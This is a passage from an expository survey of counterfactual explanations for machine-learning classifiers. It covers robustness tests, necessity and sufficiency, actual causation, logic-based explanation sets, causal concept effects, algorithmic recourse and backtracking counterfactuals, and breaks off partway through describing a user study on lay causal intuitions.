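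One way to test a counterfactual's stability is to add slight noise to it or compress the file, then check whether the new label remains. An image that only just crosses the decision boundary may cross back. FiRe's threshold of 0.85 provides some margin, as does the target of full certainty that Mertes and colleagues chose. Guo and colleagues evaluate MaskDiME with metrics that are now common in the field, but these include no separate test of stability. They report how far the classifier's output shifts between the original image and the counterfactual, but a large shift is not direct evidence that the label would survive small disturbances.

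The other check is whether a second classifier also changes its prediction. Bender, Herrmann and colleagues train a new network, with different starting weights, to imitate the original classifier. An adversarial pattern often depends on one network's exact weights, so it usually shouldn't change the copy's prediction, whereas a change to an attribute that both networks use should change both predictions. The second classifier has to be an imitation because a network that learned independently from the data might follow a different rule, so its disagreement would not be evidence about the counterfactual.

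This test changes the ranking of the methods considerably. In one experiment, the researchers added a copyright tag to the corner of face photographs so that the tag correlated with smiling. In another, they chose tissue samples from the Camelyon17 dataset so that all the malignant samples came from one hospital and all the benign ones from another. Each cell below gives the flip rate, followed by the share of those flips that also worked on the second classifier. ACE and FastDiME are two other diffusion methods.

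| Method | Faces with a copyright tag | Tissue samples |
|---|---|---|
| ACE | 34.0%, 55.9% | 56.5%, 29.2% |
| DiME | 88.5%, 12.4% | 93.0%, 44.6% |
| FastDiME | 57.5%, 14.8% | 77.5%, 60.0% |
| Smooth counterfactual explorer | 94.0%, 100% | 53.0%, 100% |

DiME flipped 88.5% of the predictions on the faces, but only about 11% of all attempts also worked on the second classifier. On the tissue samples, the smooth counterfactual explorer had the lowest flip rate of the four but produced the most flips that passed both tests.

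The comparison probably favours the smooth counterfactual explorer somewhat, because this method uses one imitation of the classifier to find its edits and the test uses another. Invisible patterns can also transfer between networks. In later work on foundation models, Bender, Kunz and colleagues treat such scores as necessary but not sufficient, and give more weight to whether the counterfactuals help repair a classifier.

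For the repair test, researchers retrain the classifier on counterfactuals that changed only a shortcut, keeping the original label, and measure the share of its errors that disappear on data without the shortcut. If accuracy rises from 80% to 90%, half the errors are gone, so the gain is 50%. On the faces with a copyright tag, the gain was 69.6% for the smooth counterfactual explorer, 37.8% for ACE and 3.0% for DiME. This is better evidence than a realism score, because the repair works only if the counterfactuals expose the shortcut. However, the researchers had planted the shortcut themselves, and a simulated user who already knew the right answer chose which counterfactuals to use, whereas nobody knows that answer in advance for an ordinary classifier.

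## Necessary and sufficient features

A counterfactual image can pass all of these checks without showing which of its changes mattered. In the mole example, the counterfactual had both paler pigment and fewer brown spots around the mole. The changed prediction proves that these changes together are enough to alter it, but not that each was necessary or that attributes that stayed the same, such as the mole's size, are irrelevant.

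One flip establishes little about which features the classifier responds to. In a simplified case, the mole has two features, dark pigment (A) and an irregular border (B), each coded 1 if present and 0 if absent. The classifier labels the original, (1, 1), malignant and the counterfactual, (0, 0), benign. Four rules fit these outputs: the classifier may respond to the pigment alone, the border alone, only both together, or either one. An auditor can find out which by running the classifier on (0, 1) and (1, 0). With ten altered features instead of two, there would be 1,022 intermediate pictures to test.

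The closest counterfactual contains no unnecessary changes if every extra change adds to the distance. But most methods for images follow a gradient or make one change at a time, so they aren't guaranteed to find the closest counterfactual.

### Two rules with the same Shapley values

Of the four rules, AND (malignant only if both features are present) and OR (malignant if either is present) show most clearly what each kind of explanation leaves out.

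| Input (A, B) | A AND B | A OR B |
|---|---|---|
| (1, 1) | 1 | 1 |
| (0, 1) | 0 | 1 |
| (1, 0) | 0 | 1 |
| (0, 0) | 0 | 0 |

Under AND, each feature of the original mole is necessary for the prediction, because changing it alone changes the output. Under OR, each feature is sufficient, because the output stays at 1 as long as that feature keeps its value, even if the other changes.

With (0, 0) as the baseline, both rules give each feature a Shapley value of 0.5. Under AND, revealing A adds 0 if it comes first and 1 if it comes second. Under OR, it adds 1 if it comes first and 0 if it comes second, so the average is the same. The calculation for B is identical. According to *Sufficient and Necessary Explanations (and What Lies in Between)* (2024), Covert, Lundberg and Lee showed that each term in the Shapley formula measures a feature's sufficiency relative to a particular set of other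 features. Averaging these terms hides whether a feature can produce the output alone or only together with the other one.

The smallest counterfactuals do differ, since changing either feature is enough under AND, while both have to change under OR. But they can mislead too. Under AND, a dermatologist who sees only the version with paler pigment may think the border doesn't matter, although smoothing the border would have worked equally well. Under OR, the only counterfactual is a mole with paler pigment and a smoother border. A viewer could easily conclude that the classifier requires both dark pigment and an irregular border, which is the AND rule.

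Editing one feature at a time is even less informative under OR. Making the pigment paler leaves the output at 1, and so does smoothing the border, so an auditor who tries each edit separately may conclude that the classifier ignores both features. Gradients can mislead in the same way. If OR is written as A + B − AB, its gradient at (1, 1) is zero for both features, whereas the gradient of AB, the formula for AND, is 1 for both. The problem grows with the number of features. If any one of ten features is enough for a malignant prediction and a mole has all ten, a search that changes at most nine will not find a counterfactual.

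### Actual causation

It seems wrong to say that neither feature caused the prediction under OR. The same problem arises in law, where the usual test for whether an event caused an outcome is whether the outcome would have happened without it. This test fails when two events were each enough to produce the outcome, a situation called overdetermination. Theories of actual causation, which concern the causes of one particular event, are meant to handle such cases.

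Halpern and Pearl (2001), in *Causes and Explanations*, give an example with the same structure as the mole. Two arsonists drop lit matches in a dry forest, which burns down. In one version either match would have been enough, and in the other it took both. On their definition, a variable's value is an actual cause of an outcome if it meets three conditions:

- The variable had that value, and the outcome occurred.
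- There is some setting of the other variables, called a contingency, under which changing this variable would change the outcome. The contingency must not prevent the outcome by itself.
- The cause contains nothing superfluous. Dropping a match and sneezing is not a cause of the fire, because dropping the match is enough.

The second condition deals with overdetermination. Suppose we keep the first match but assume the second arsonist dropped nothing. If either match is enough to start the fire, the fire now depends on the first match, which is therefore a cause. The second match is a cause by the same argument. Under OR, dark pigment and an irregular border are both causes of the malignant prediction, even though changing either one alone wouldn't change the prediction. But they are also both causes under AND, so this definition doesn't distinguish the rules any better than Shapley values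 do.

*A Modification of the Halpern-Pearl Definition of Causality* (Halpern, 2015) allows a test for causation to hold other variables fixed only at the values they actually had. One reason is that holding them at other values can make something count as a cause when it isn't. Suppose an assassin decides not to poison someone's coffee, a bodyguard adds an antidote anyway, and the person survives. The earlier definition counts the antidote as a cause of survival because it would have mattered if the coffee had been poisoned.

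With this restriction, the border has to stay irregular while the pigment changes, so under OR the pigment alone is not a cause. The cause is the dark pigment and irregular border together. Under AND, each feature is a cause by itself. In this example, the causes are exactly the sets of features that the smallest counterfactuals change. *Tracing Actual Causes with Counterfactual Witness Maps* (2026) adds a measure of responsibility, which is 1 divided by the number of variables that have to change or be held in place. Each feature's responsibility is ½ under OR and 1 under AND, so responsibility, unlike Shapley values, differs between the two rules.

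Intuition can support either definition, since many people would call each match a cause of the fire. Halpern knows of no convincing way to show that a definition of causation is right, and thinks the best anyone can do is show that it is useful.

### Causes as parts of explanations

Beckers (2022), in *Causal Explanations and XAI*, judges definitions by whether they help people decide what to do. The full definitions cover inputs that affect one another, as when a higher income leads to higher savings. When the inputs are independent, they amount to the following:

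- A sufficient explanation is a set of feature values that guarantees the output, whatever values the other features take. It is a good one if no part of it is superfluous.
- A counterfactual explanation gives actual and alternative values for some features and lists other features that keep their values. Together with the listed features, the actual values guarantee the actual output and the alternative values guarantee a different one.
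- An actual cause is a part of a good sufficient explanation that an alternative value could not replace.

Beckers proves that every counterfactual explanation contains at least one actual cause. The reason is fairly simple when the inputs are independent. The actual values of the changed and unchanged features together guarantee the original output. The unchanged features can't guarantee it by themselves, since they have the same values in the counterfactual, where the output is different. So if we remove everything superfluous from the full set, at least one changed feature must remain.

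The OR rule shows that the converse is false. Dark pigment is an actual cause because it guarantees a malignant prediction and pale pigment doesn't. Yet no counterfactual explanation changes the pigment alone.

Beckers gives a similar loan example. The bank approves applicants if their income plus five times their savings exceeds 225,000. One applicant earns 250,000 and has savings of 125,000. Either is enough for approval, so changing the income alone would not have led to a refusal. But an income of 250,000 rather than 200,000 is an actual cause of the approval, because 250,000 guarantees it even without savings and 200,000 doesn't. The applicant would want to know this before taking a job that pays 200,000 and spending the savings.

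For the same reason, Beckers proposes using actual causes to judge fairness. Suppose Billy rejects every religious applicant to a firm and Cindy rejects all the others. Billy rejects a religious applicant for being religious, but a test that changes only the applicant's religion finds no discrimination, because Cindy would have rejected the applicant instead.

### Measuring necessity and sufficiency

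In *Towards Unifying Feature Attribution and Counterfactual Explanations*, Kommiya Mothilal, Mahajan and colleagues (2020) tested whether the features that LIME and SHAP rank highest are necessary or sufficient. The group, which included the creators of DiCE, used models that predict income, loan repayment and credit risk, with 200 people from each dataset.

To measure a feature's necessity, they let DiCE and the method of Wachter and colleagues change only that feature, and recorded how often the search found a distinct, valid counterfactual. To measure its sufficiency, they fixed the feature and let all the others vary:

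sufficiency = success rate with every feature free − success rate with this feature fixed.

If a search is set to return one counterfactual, each feature in the AND rule scores 1 for necessity and 0 for sufficiency. These scores are reversed for features in the OR rule.

In the credit data, which has 20 features, none of the three top-ranked features scored above 50% for necessity, and they often scored below 30%. Changing the other 17 features together almost always changed the model's decision. The loan data was different because it included a grade that the lending company assigns from the borrower's credit score and other factors. LIME ranked this grade first for 98% of borrowers, and changing LIME's top feature alone nearly always changed the decision when the search asked for only one counterfactual. Higher-ranked features generally had higher necessity scores, so the rankings contained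 some information about necessity.

Sufficiency was close to zero for the top features in the income and credit data. With DiCE, even the loan grade scored below 20%. The method of Wachter and colleagues sometimes gave higher scores on the loan data, but only because it had trouble finding several distinct counterfactuals.

The necessity test is somewhat unfair to the top features. A search that can change 17 features has many more options than one that can change a single feature. The score also counts only distinct counterfactuals, and a yes-or-no feature can supply only one, so its necessity score can't exceed one eighth when the search is set to find eight. Still, the results are good evidence against assuming that changing the top-ranked feature will change the decision, or that keeping it will preserve the decision.

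Kommiya Mothilal and colleagues also ranked features by how often the counterfactuals changed them. These rankings agreed well with those of LIME and SHAP on the loan data, where every method ranked the grade highly. On the credit data, the correlation between DiCE's scores and those of LIME or SHAP was below 0.25, and it could become negative when DiCE produced more counterfactuals. For 98% of the applicants, DiCE's two most important features were the number of existing credits at the bank and the number of dependants, which LIME ranked 13th and 18th.

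The researchers attribute much of the disagreement to a difference in aims, since counterfactual methods look for necessary features while LIME and SHAP lean towards sufficient ones. This can't explain all of it, because on the credit data Wachter and colleagues' counterfactual method agreed more with LIME and SHAP than with DiCE, the other counterfactual method. DiCE also rewards variety, which makes it more likely to change features that a search for a single counterfactual would leave unchanged.

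In a model that used 222 features to predict hospital admissions, even LIME and SHAP barely correlated with each other. Changing LIME's third-ranked feature produced nearly twice as many counterfactuals as changing its first or second. For about a quarter of the patients, that third feature was the severity level assigned by the triage nurse. *A unified framework for evaluating the robustness of machine-learning interpretability* (2026) still uses necessity and sufficiency scores of this kind to test LIME and SHAP.

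### Sets that fix a prediction and sets that can alter it

These scores depend on which counterfactuals a search happens to find. Logic-based methods avoid this problem by reasoning about every possible input. They look for two kinds of feature set. A fixing set, which researchers call an abductive explanation, guarantees the prediction as long as its features keep their values. An altering set, or contrastive explanation, contains features that could change the prediction if they took some other values and everything else stayed the same. A set of either kind is minimal if removing any feature would stop it from meeting its definition. AND has one minimal fixing set, {A, B}, and two minimal altering sets, {A} and {B}, while OR has two minimal fixing sets, {A} and {B}, and one minimal altering set, {A, B}.

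Ignatiev, Narodytska and colleagues (2020), in *On Relating 'Why?' and 'Why Not?' Explanations*, use a model that predicts whether someone will read or skip a text. The prediction is "reads" if the text is short and either starts a new thread or has a known author. Take a short text by a known author that starts a new thread and that the person would see at work. Its altering sets are {length} and {thread, author}, because a long text would be skipped and so would a follow-up by an unknown author. Its fixing sets are {length, thread} and {length, author}. (The paper lists only {length, thread}, but the rule also predicts "reads" for every short text by a known author.)

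Each fixing set here contains at least one feature from every altering set. Ignatiev and colleagues proved that this always holds, and that the fixing sets are exactly the minimal sets with this property. If a fixing set shared no feature with some altering set, changing the features in the altering set could change the prediction while the fixing set stayed in place, but a fixing set guarantees the prediction. Conversely, if a set includes a feature from every altering set, the features outside it contain no complete altering set, so changing them can't change the prediction. The same holds with the two kinds of set swapped, so anyone who has all the sets of one kind can work out all the sets of the other.

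As a result, a feature is in some fixing set exactly when it is in some altering set, as *Logic-Based Explainability in Machine Learning* (2022) states. The place of reading is in no set of either kind, so it is irrelevant to this prediction. A single counterfactual cannot show that a feature is irrelevant, because a feature missing from one altering set may be in another.

An altering set doesn't guarantee that every change to its features will change the prediction. In *Axiomatic Foundations of Counterfactual Explanations*, Amgoud and Cooper (2026) describe a classifier that recommends an outing based on the temperature and a friend's favourite activity. On a freezing day, it recommends the cinema for a friend who likes reading. It would recommend the mountain if the friend liked skiing, but still the cinema if the friend liked climbing. The statement "if the friend did not like reading,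 the recommendation would be different" is therefore false, although a counterfactual exists. Amgoud and Cooper found that nearly all existing counterfactual methods identify a change that is sufficient for a new prediction, rather than a feature value whose absence would always produce one.

Whether a change flips the output can also depend on the features left unchanged. Ignatiev, Stuckey and Marques-Silva (2026), in *On Formal Counterfactual Explanations*, consider a rule that outputs 1 if x₁ and x₂ are both 1 or if x₃ is 1. For the input (1, 0, 0), changing either x₂ or x₃ flips the output from 0 to 1, and the two counterfactuals are equally close to the input. But changing x₂ works only if x₁ stays at 1, while changing x₃ works whatever the values of the other features. An ordinary counterfactual explanation doesn't show this difference.

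They measured how many features have to stay the same for 3,755 predictions on 21 tabular datasets, which averaged 27 features. For small neural networks, a median of only one feature had to change to alter the prediction, but a median of 17 others had to keep their values to guarantee the new output. For tree-based models, the medians were one changed feature and seven fixed ones. The researchers also tried to list every counterfactual that changed the fewest features in the tree-based models, counting inputs that the trees can't distinguish as one. In the cases that finished within five minutes, the median was 19 counterfactuals and the maximum was 17,697.

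These networks had at most 1,121 adjustable parameters, far fewer than an image classifier has. A guarantee about an image's label can also be weak. In a photograph of a washbasin from *Sufficient, Necessary and Complete Causal Explanations in Image Classification* (2025), a very small set of pixels was sufficient for the label, but with a confidence of only 0.04.

### Which question each explanation answers

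Someone who wants a different decision needs an altering set, new values for the features in it, and a list of what must stay the same. A counterfactual explanation usually provides the first two but not the list. Someone who already has the decision they want, like Beckers's loan applicant, needs a fixing set to know what they can safely change. Shapley values only divide up the difference from the baseline, which doesn't determine which features are necessary or sufficient, as AND and OR show.

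A developer looking for shortcuts needs to test combinations of features. If a classifier calls a mole malignant whenever the photograph contains a ruler or hair, and a photograph contains both, erasing only one doesn't change the classification. The developer has to erase both to see any effect, and then restore each separately to find out that either is enough on its own.

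## Causes of a prediction and causes in the world

Erasing a ruler from a photograph and running the classifier again is an experiment on the classifier, and it can support a causal conclusion just as other experiments can. The argument has four premises:

1. The classifier is a function that an auditor can run on any input.
2. Choosing the input by hand is an intervention, so no hidden third factor can account for a difference in the output.
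3. The edit changed the attribute that the auditor names and nothing else that affects the output.
4. The output changed.

Therefore, the attribute is a cause of the prediction, at least for this photograph and with the rest of the photograph as it is.

It is usually safe to treat the classifier as a function, because most trained image classifiers return the same scores whenever they receive the same pixels. The auditor still has to use the same weights, preprocessing and threshold for both runs. If a supplier updates the software between them, the comparison mixes the effects of the edit and the update.

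A classifier is much easier to study than a patient because the auditor can intervene on everything that directly affects its output. People who take a drug often differ from people who don't, and those differences may explain why they recover. With an image classifier, the lighting, the hospital and the disease can affect the output only through the picture. Goyal, Feder and colleagues (2019), in *Explaining Classifiers with Causal Concept Effect (CaCE)*, draw this as a diagram in which concepts such as objects and lighting cause the image, and the image alone causes the output. The arrows into the image represent the process that produces photographs, which nobody fully understands. The arrow out of the image represents the classifier, which the auditor can run. Some medical systems also take the patient's age or sex as an input, and then the auditor has to keep these constant too.

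Most of the doubt concerns the edit, which may have changed other attributes along with the named one or added an invisible adversarial pattern. Sometimes no edit could isolate the attribute. Goyal and colleagues assume that one concept can change while all the others stay the same, but they point out that this may fail for concepts that exclude each other. For example, an edit can't turn a daylight scene into a night scene and keep the daylight.

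An output that stays the same doesn't prove that the attribute is irrelevant, because another attribute may be enough for the same prediction.

### A correlation without an effect

Goyal and colleagues defined the causal concept effect to measure how much a concept changes a classifier's output on average:

effect = E[f(I) | do(C = 1)] − E[f(I) | do(C = 0)].

Here f(I) is the classifier's output for image I, E is the average over images, and C is 1 if the concept is present and 0 if it is absent. Without the "do", the formula gives the difference between the average output for images that happen to contain the concept and the average for images that don't.

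A feature can be strongly associated with a model's predictions without affecting them. Suppose a classifier predicts "malignant" whenever a photograph contains a ruler and "benign" otherwise. If a ruler appears in 80% of photographs of dark lesions and 20% of photographs of light ones, the classifier labels 80% of the dark lesions malignant but only 20% of the light ones. Someone reading through its past predictions would think that darkness mattered a great deal. But darkening the lesion in any of these photographs would not change the output as long as the ruler was left alone, whereas adding or removing a ruler always would.

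This result depends on leaving the ruler unchanged. Suppose dermatologists are more likely to measure a lesion with a ruler if it is dark. If a lesion darkened before the appointment, the chance of a malignant prediction would then rise from 0.2 to 0.8. Darkness would have an effect of 0.6 on predictions in the clinic, all of it through the ruler, and an effect of 0 in the editing software. The definition that Goyal and colleagues use gives 0 because it changes one concept and holds the others fixed. That is the right answer for an auditor who wants to know what the classifier responds to, but a clinic that wants to forecast how many patients the classifier will flag needs the effect of 0.6.

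Goyal and colleagues tested the distinction on a classifier that sorted pictures of a single bar into horizontal and vertical. They controlled how often each kind was red or green, and they could recolour a bar without changing anything else, so they knew the true effect of colour on its predictions. In one dataset, 90% of the horizontal bars were red and 90% of the vertical bars were green. The classifier still learned to ignore colour, so the true effect was 0, but TCAV, a method for detecting concepts in a network's internal features, gave colour the highest possible score of 1.0.

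The next table shows results for other mixtures of colours. The generator in the last two columns is a variational autoencoder, which pairs a network that generates images with an encoder that compresses an image into a short list of numbers.

| Red bars among horizontal / vertical | True effect | Plain difference | TCAV | Generator, new pairs | Generator, edited images |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
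| 60% / 40% | 0.00 | 0.21 | 0.76 | 0.02 | 0.00 |
| 98% / 2% | 0.47 | 0.97 | 0.96 | 0.49 | 0.26 |
| 99% / 1% | 0.58 | 1.00 | 1.00 | 0.59 | 0.30 |
| 99% / 50% | 0.39 | 0.69 | 0.96 | 0.44 | 0.04 |

The classifiers used colour when it predicted the answer almost perfectly, but much less than the plain difference suggests. How much a classifier relies on a correlation also depends on how hard the task is without it. When the researchers pasted an object into photographs of rooms, classifiers ignored the object unless the rooms were hard to tell apart, as bathrooms and showers are.

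The generator gave good estimates when it drew pairs of new pictures that differed only in the requested colour. It did worse when it encoded an existing picture and redrew it with the colour switched, which is closer to what a counterfactual explanation does. In the last row, the estimate from this second procedure was close to zero, although the true effect was 0.39. This may be because the procedure compares an original picture with a redrawn one, which mixes the effect of colour with the effect of redrawing.

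Correlations in the generator's training data can also distort the estimate. If a generator draws a ruler in 80% of the lesion pictures it darkens and 20% of those it lightens, the estimated effect of darkness is 0.6, the same misleading figure obtained from the past predictions.

Goyal and colleagues suggest two checks for such failures. Changing the class itself should have a large effect on a reasonably accurate classifier, while changing a meaningless label that the researchers attached to images at random should have no effect. On coloured digits, changing the class had an effect of 0.152, out of a maximum of 0.2, and changing the random label had an effect of 0.003. Failing either check suggests that the estimates are badly wrong, but a generator can pass both and still add rulers to dark lesions.

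### Why nothing follows about the real outcome

Even if the auditor has established all four premises, the conclusion is only about the prediction. The reason, as Kladny, von Kügelgen and colleagues (2023) explain in *Deep Backtracking Counterfactuals for Causally Compliant Explanations*, is that a model's prediction is always an effect of its input, but the true label may be a cause of the input or share a common cause with it.

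Consider a model that predicts whether people earn at least £30,000. Suppose that in its training data, some attribute always accompanies a high salary. There are at least three ways this could happen:

| Connection in the world | Example | If someone edits the model's input | If someone changes the attribute in real life |
|---|---|---|---|
| The attribute raises salary | An advanced degree | The prediction changes | The salary changes |
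| A high salary leads to the attribute | Renting a penthouse | The prediction changes | The salary stays the same |
| Something else leads to both | An office plant, if senior staff get both an office and higher pay | The prediction changes | The salary stays the same |

The training data could be the same in all three cases apart from the attribute's name. Training would then produce the same model, with the same counterfactuals, so no number of counterfactuals can show which row describes the world. Finding that out takes a real-world experiment or outside knowledge of what determines people's earnings.

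Diagnosis from images usually resembles the penthouse case, because the disease affects how the patient looks. A cream that bleached a melanoma might change the classifier's prediction to benign while leaving the cancer untreated, which would be dangerous.

Confusing the two kinds of cause can also make an explanation of the model worse. In *Counterfactual Visual Explanation via Causally-Guided Adversarial Steering*, Qiao, Liu and colleagues (2025) present CECAS, a method that tries to avoid changing "spurious" factors, which correlate with the label without causing it. They argue that when a classifier distinguishes "stop" from "go" signs, changing the sign's content is more informative to people than changing its shape. CECAS separates the network's internal features into causal and spurious ones, trains a second classifier to predict the label from the spurious ones alone, and penalises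 any edit that changes this second classifier's output.

This makes sense if the goal is to suggest a meaningful change in the real world, and it may prevent some of the unintended edits that Qiao and colleagues criticise in other methods. But they acknowledge that the classifier may rely on the spurious factors. An auditor looking for such shortcuts needs to see the edits that CECAS suppresses. For the classifier that uses only rulers, a method that kept the ruler in place could never show that adding or removing it changes the prediction. The method would either find no counterfactual or flip the prediction through an accidental weakness of the network, and the auditor might conclude that the classifier examines the lesion.

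### From an explanation to an action

A rejected loan applicant doesn't need to change the world's true causes of repayment to get a different decision. It is enough to change what the bank's model receives. Yet the applicant has to do this by acting in the world, where changing one feature often changes others. Karimi, Schölkopf and Valera (2020), in *Algorithmic Recourse*, show how much this matters with the same approval rule that Beckers used:

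income + 5 × savings ≥ 225,000.

An applicant with an income of $75,000 and savings of $25,000 scores 200,000, which is 25,000 too low. Raising income alone by $25,000, to $100,000, would close the gap, and so would raising savings alone by $5,000, to $30,000. An ordinary counterfactual explanation would give one of these two changes.

Now suppose people save 30% of their income, apart from an amount U that differs from person to person:

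savings = 0.3 × income + U.

Karimi and colleagues calculate the effect of a raise for this applicant in three steps. First, they work out U from the applicant's current income and savings: 25,000 − 22,500 = 2,500. Then they set income to a new value, and finally they calculate savings from the equation, keeping U at 2,500. Each extra dollar of income now adds 1 + 5 × 0.3 = 2.5 to the score, so a raise of $10,000 is just enough. It brings the applicant's income to $85,000 and savings to $28,000, for a score of 85,000 + 5 × 28,000 = 225,000.

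The result is further from the applicant's present situation than the counterfactual with $5,000 more in savings. But the applicant only has to get the raise, and this takes about half as much effort by the researchers' measure, which divides each change by the feature's range. They therefore search for the set of actions that takes the least effort instead of the nearest set of feature values.

Side effects can also make a counterfactual fail. Suppose better-paid jobs are in more expensive cities, so that each extra dollar of income reduces savings by 10 cents. An applicant who follows the first explanation and raises their income to $100,000 then has only $22,500 in savings. The score is 212,500, and the bank refuses again. Karimi and colleagues give a similar example about rice. A counterfactual for a crop-yield model might be a field at a higher altitude, but if every 100 metres of altitude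 lowers the temperature by 1°C, moving the field could leave the prediction unchanged. They prove that changing the features listed in an explanation is generally certain to produce the feature values it describes only if those features don't affect any others.

The interventions described so far set a variable to a fixed value, which cuts it off from its usual causes. Some actions instead add to a variable and leave those causes in place. Someone who borrows $5,000 from family adds to their savings but can keep putting money aside as before, and a dose of insulin adds to what the body produces without switching off its own regulation. Some variables, such as a credit score, can change only through other variables, and a single action, such as taking a new job, may change both income and length of employment.

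In a test on German credit data, a model rated a 32-year-old man as a risky customer for a loan of $1,938 over 24 months. Under the nearest counterfactual, he would have to wait six years. Under the causal method, he would wait one year and borrow $800 less, which would also shorten the predicted repayment period to 22 months. The calculated effort was 42% lower with the causal method. For 50 rejected people, actions based on ordinary counterfactuals required on average 39% more effort than the causal ones with one type of model and 65% more with another.

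These figures assume that the causal equations are correct. The researchers chose which features affect which, fitted straight lines to the data and calculated the effort with a formula of their own. They call the dependence on the true causal model their main limitation, and add that ordinary counterfactual methods depend on one too, because they implicitly assume that the features don't affect one another. According to *Redefining Counterfactual Explanations for Reinforcement Learning* (2022), no method can guarantee recourse without the full causal model, but a probabilistic method can use the causal graph alone, which shows what affects what without giving the equations, to find actions that are likely to work.

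Even a correct causal model of income and savings doesn't show whether a change that leads to approval also makes repayment more likely. Borrowing $5,000 from family would cause the bank to approve an applicant, but the applicant would then have a second debt. They would probably be no more likely to repay the bank, and might even be less likely.

### Counterfactuals that change the past

All the causal claims so far depend on interventions, but people also use what-if statements to imagine a different past. The earlier patient with melanoma has a mole with a darkness of 7. Would this patient have had melanoma if the mole had been paler? If somebody had lightened the mole, the patient would still have had melanoma. But a doctor might reasonably answer "probably not", meaning that a paler mole would have had a different history.

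The doctor's answer is a backtracking counterfactual. In a deterministic world, an event could have turned out differently only if a causal law had failed or earlier conditions had been different. An intervention represents a failed law by overriding one equation and keeping the background conditions, which are the U terms in a structural causal model. Backtracking keeps every equation and changes the background conditions instead. *Backtracking Counterfactuals* (von Kügelgen, Mohamed and Beckers, 2022) gave the first general definition of backtracking for these models.

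The loan applicant shows the difference. Suppose we ask what would have been the case if the applicant's savings had been $30,000:

| | Income | U | Savings | Score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Actual situation | 75,000 | 2,500 | 25,000 | 200,000 |
| Intervention on savings | 75,000 | 2,500 | 30,000 | 225,000 |
| Backtracking to U alone | 75,000 | 7,500 | 30,000 | 225,000 |
| Backtracking to income alone | 91,667 | 2,500 | 30,000 | 241,667 |

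The intervention violates the savings equation, since an income of 75,000 and a U of 2,500 should give savings of only 25,000. Both backtracking answers satisfy the equation, one by supposing that the applicant was thriftier or luckier and the other by supposing that the applicant earned more. Any mixture of the two also satisfies it, so backtracking has infinitely many answers here, while the intervention has only one.

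To choose among them, von Kügelgen and colleagues assign each alternative background u* a weight that depends on the actual background u. One option is

weight ∝ exp(−d(u*, u)),

where d is a distance, so backgrounds close to the actual one count for more. As with ordinary counterfactual explanations, the distance can decide the answer. If d is the sum of squared changes in dollars, the closest background has an income only about $1,400 higher, and almost all the extra savings come from U. But in the artificial data that Karimi and colleagues used, income varies far more between people than U does, with standard deviations of about $31,600 and $2,500. Dividing each change by its standard deviation before squaring it makes the closest income about $15,600 higher, and U hardly changes.

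De Aguas and Jullum (2026) argue in *Scope-Restricted Backtracking Counterfactuals* that observational data can't generally settle which distance is right. Data can show how background conditions vary between people, but not which alternative past to pair with a particular person's actual past. De Aguas and Jullum let the user specify which background conditions may differ and keep the rest fixed. In the table, allowing only U to differ gives the same result as the intervention. Allowing only conditions that come after savings to differ would give no answer, because those conditions couldn't have made the savings higher.

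Other features can still change when only some background conditions are allowed to vary. De Aguas and Jullum used a causal graph from earlier research to test this on a model that predicts whether people earn more than $50,000. They let only the background condition for education vary, and looked at alternatives in which an unfavourable prediction became favourable. Education rose with an average probability of 0.996, but working hours also rose with a probability of 0.77, and occupation changed with a probability of 0.63, because the equations make both depend on education.

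### What backtracking is good for

Backtracking suits questions about how something came about. In experiments that von Kügelgen and colleagues cite, people were more likely to backtrack when asked about the causes of an imagined event, and mostly didn't when asked about its effects. *Causality Without Causal Models* (2025) notes that philosophers' closest-world accounts can also permit backtracking, depending on which world counts as closest.

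Backtracking counterfactuals don't suit questions about what to do. Von Kügelgen and colleagues prove that two causal models with the same background variables give identical backtracking answers if each setting of those variables produces the same values in both models, even if their causal arrows point in opposite directions. In the salary example, "if she had not rented a penthouse, she would have had a lower salary" can be true in the backtracking sense, because a lower salary is what would have kept her from renting one. But this doesn't mean that renting a penthouse would raise her salary.

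Von Kügelgen and colleagues point out that the method of Wachter and colleagues keeps every unlisted feature at its actual value, even if changing a listed feature would normally change it, so the method neither intervenes in a causal model of the world nor backtracks. This is a fair criticism of the method as a source of advice. As a claim about the model, though, the explanation describes an ordinary intervention, because the model can be run on an income of $100,000 with unchanged savings whether or not anyone's finances work that way.

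For images, backtracking can even make it harder to find the cause of a prediction. Kladny and colleagues used pictures of handwritten digits in which thicker strokes tend to be brighter. When they asked how a digit would have looked if it had been brighter, their backtracking method also made the strokes thicker. This produces a more natural digit than changing only the brightness. But if a classifier's prediction changed, a viewer couldn't tell whether brightness or thickness was responsible, which is the problem the third premise is supposed to exclude.

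Some researchers nevertheless propose backtracking as a source of recourse. Fatemi, Sharifian and Yassaee (2025), in *A New Approach to Backtracking Counterfactual Explanations*, minimise

d(x, x′) + λ d(u, u′),

so that both the features x and the background conditions u stay close to their actual values. With λ at 0, this is the method of Wachter and colleagues, and as λ grows it approaches the method of Kladny and colleagues. They also prove that when the features determine the background conditions exactly, one of the backtracking answers always matches the intervention, as in the loan table.

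They compared the methods using the case of a 24-year-old woman whom a credit model rated high-risk. The last column is the loan divided by the number of months, ignoring interest.

| Method | Age | Loan | Months | Monthly payment |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Actual application | 24 | $4,308 | 48 | $90 |
| Wachter and colleagues | 24 | $4,308 | 32.8 | $131 |
| Karimi and colleagues | 24 | $4,308 | 32.8 | $131 |
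| Kladny and colleagues | 27.2 | $2,727 | 35.7 | $76 |
| Fatemi and colleagues, λ = 1.2 | 24 | $3,736 | 33.3 | $112 |

Fatemi and colleagues consider their answer the most practical because it raises the monthly payment less than the methods that change only the repayment period, and changes fewer features than the method of Kladny and colleagues. The comparison is a little unfair to causal recourse. In their own test on German credit data, Karimi and colleagues treated the repayment period as something the applicant couldn't set directly, which would have ruled out the answer in the table. A plausible alternative past also may not be a plan that someone can follow. De Aguas and Jullum state that a backtracking explanation counts as recourse only if people can change the features involved and the change would work.

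### Whether people keep the two kinds of cause apart

In *Can counterfactual explanations of AI systems' predictions skew lay users' causal intuitions*, Tešić and Hahn (2022) tested whether people mistake a cause of the prediction for a cause in the world. They asked participants to advise a friend, Tom, who wanted a higher salary. Participants considered nine factors, including an advanced degree, working in the private or public sector, hours of sleep, an office plant, expensive haircuts and a penthouse apartment.

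The first experiment had 93 participants in three groups. A control group heard nothing about AI. A second group learned that an AI system used the nine factors and had predicted that Tom earned less than £30,000. A third group also received a counterfactual explanation for each factor, such as that the system would have predicted at least £30,000 if Tom had owned an office plant. The researchers had made up these explanations for the experiment.

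For each factor, participants rated from 0 to 100 how strongly they expected people with it to have higher salaries, and how strongly they would recommend that Tom acquire it to raise his salary. The first rating measures belief in a correlation, and the second is a proxy for belief in a cause. Someone may expect penthouse tenants to be rich, for example, without thinking that renting a penthouse makes people rich.

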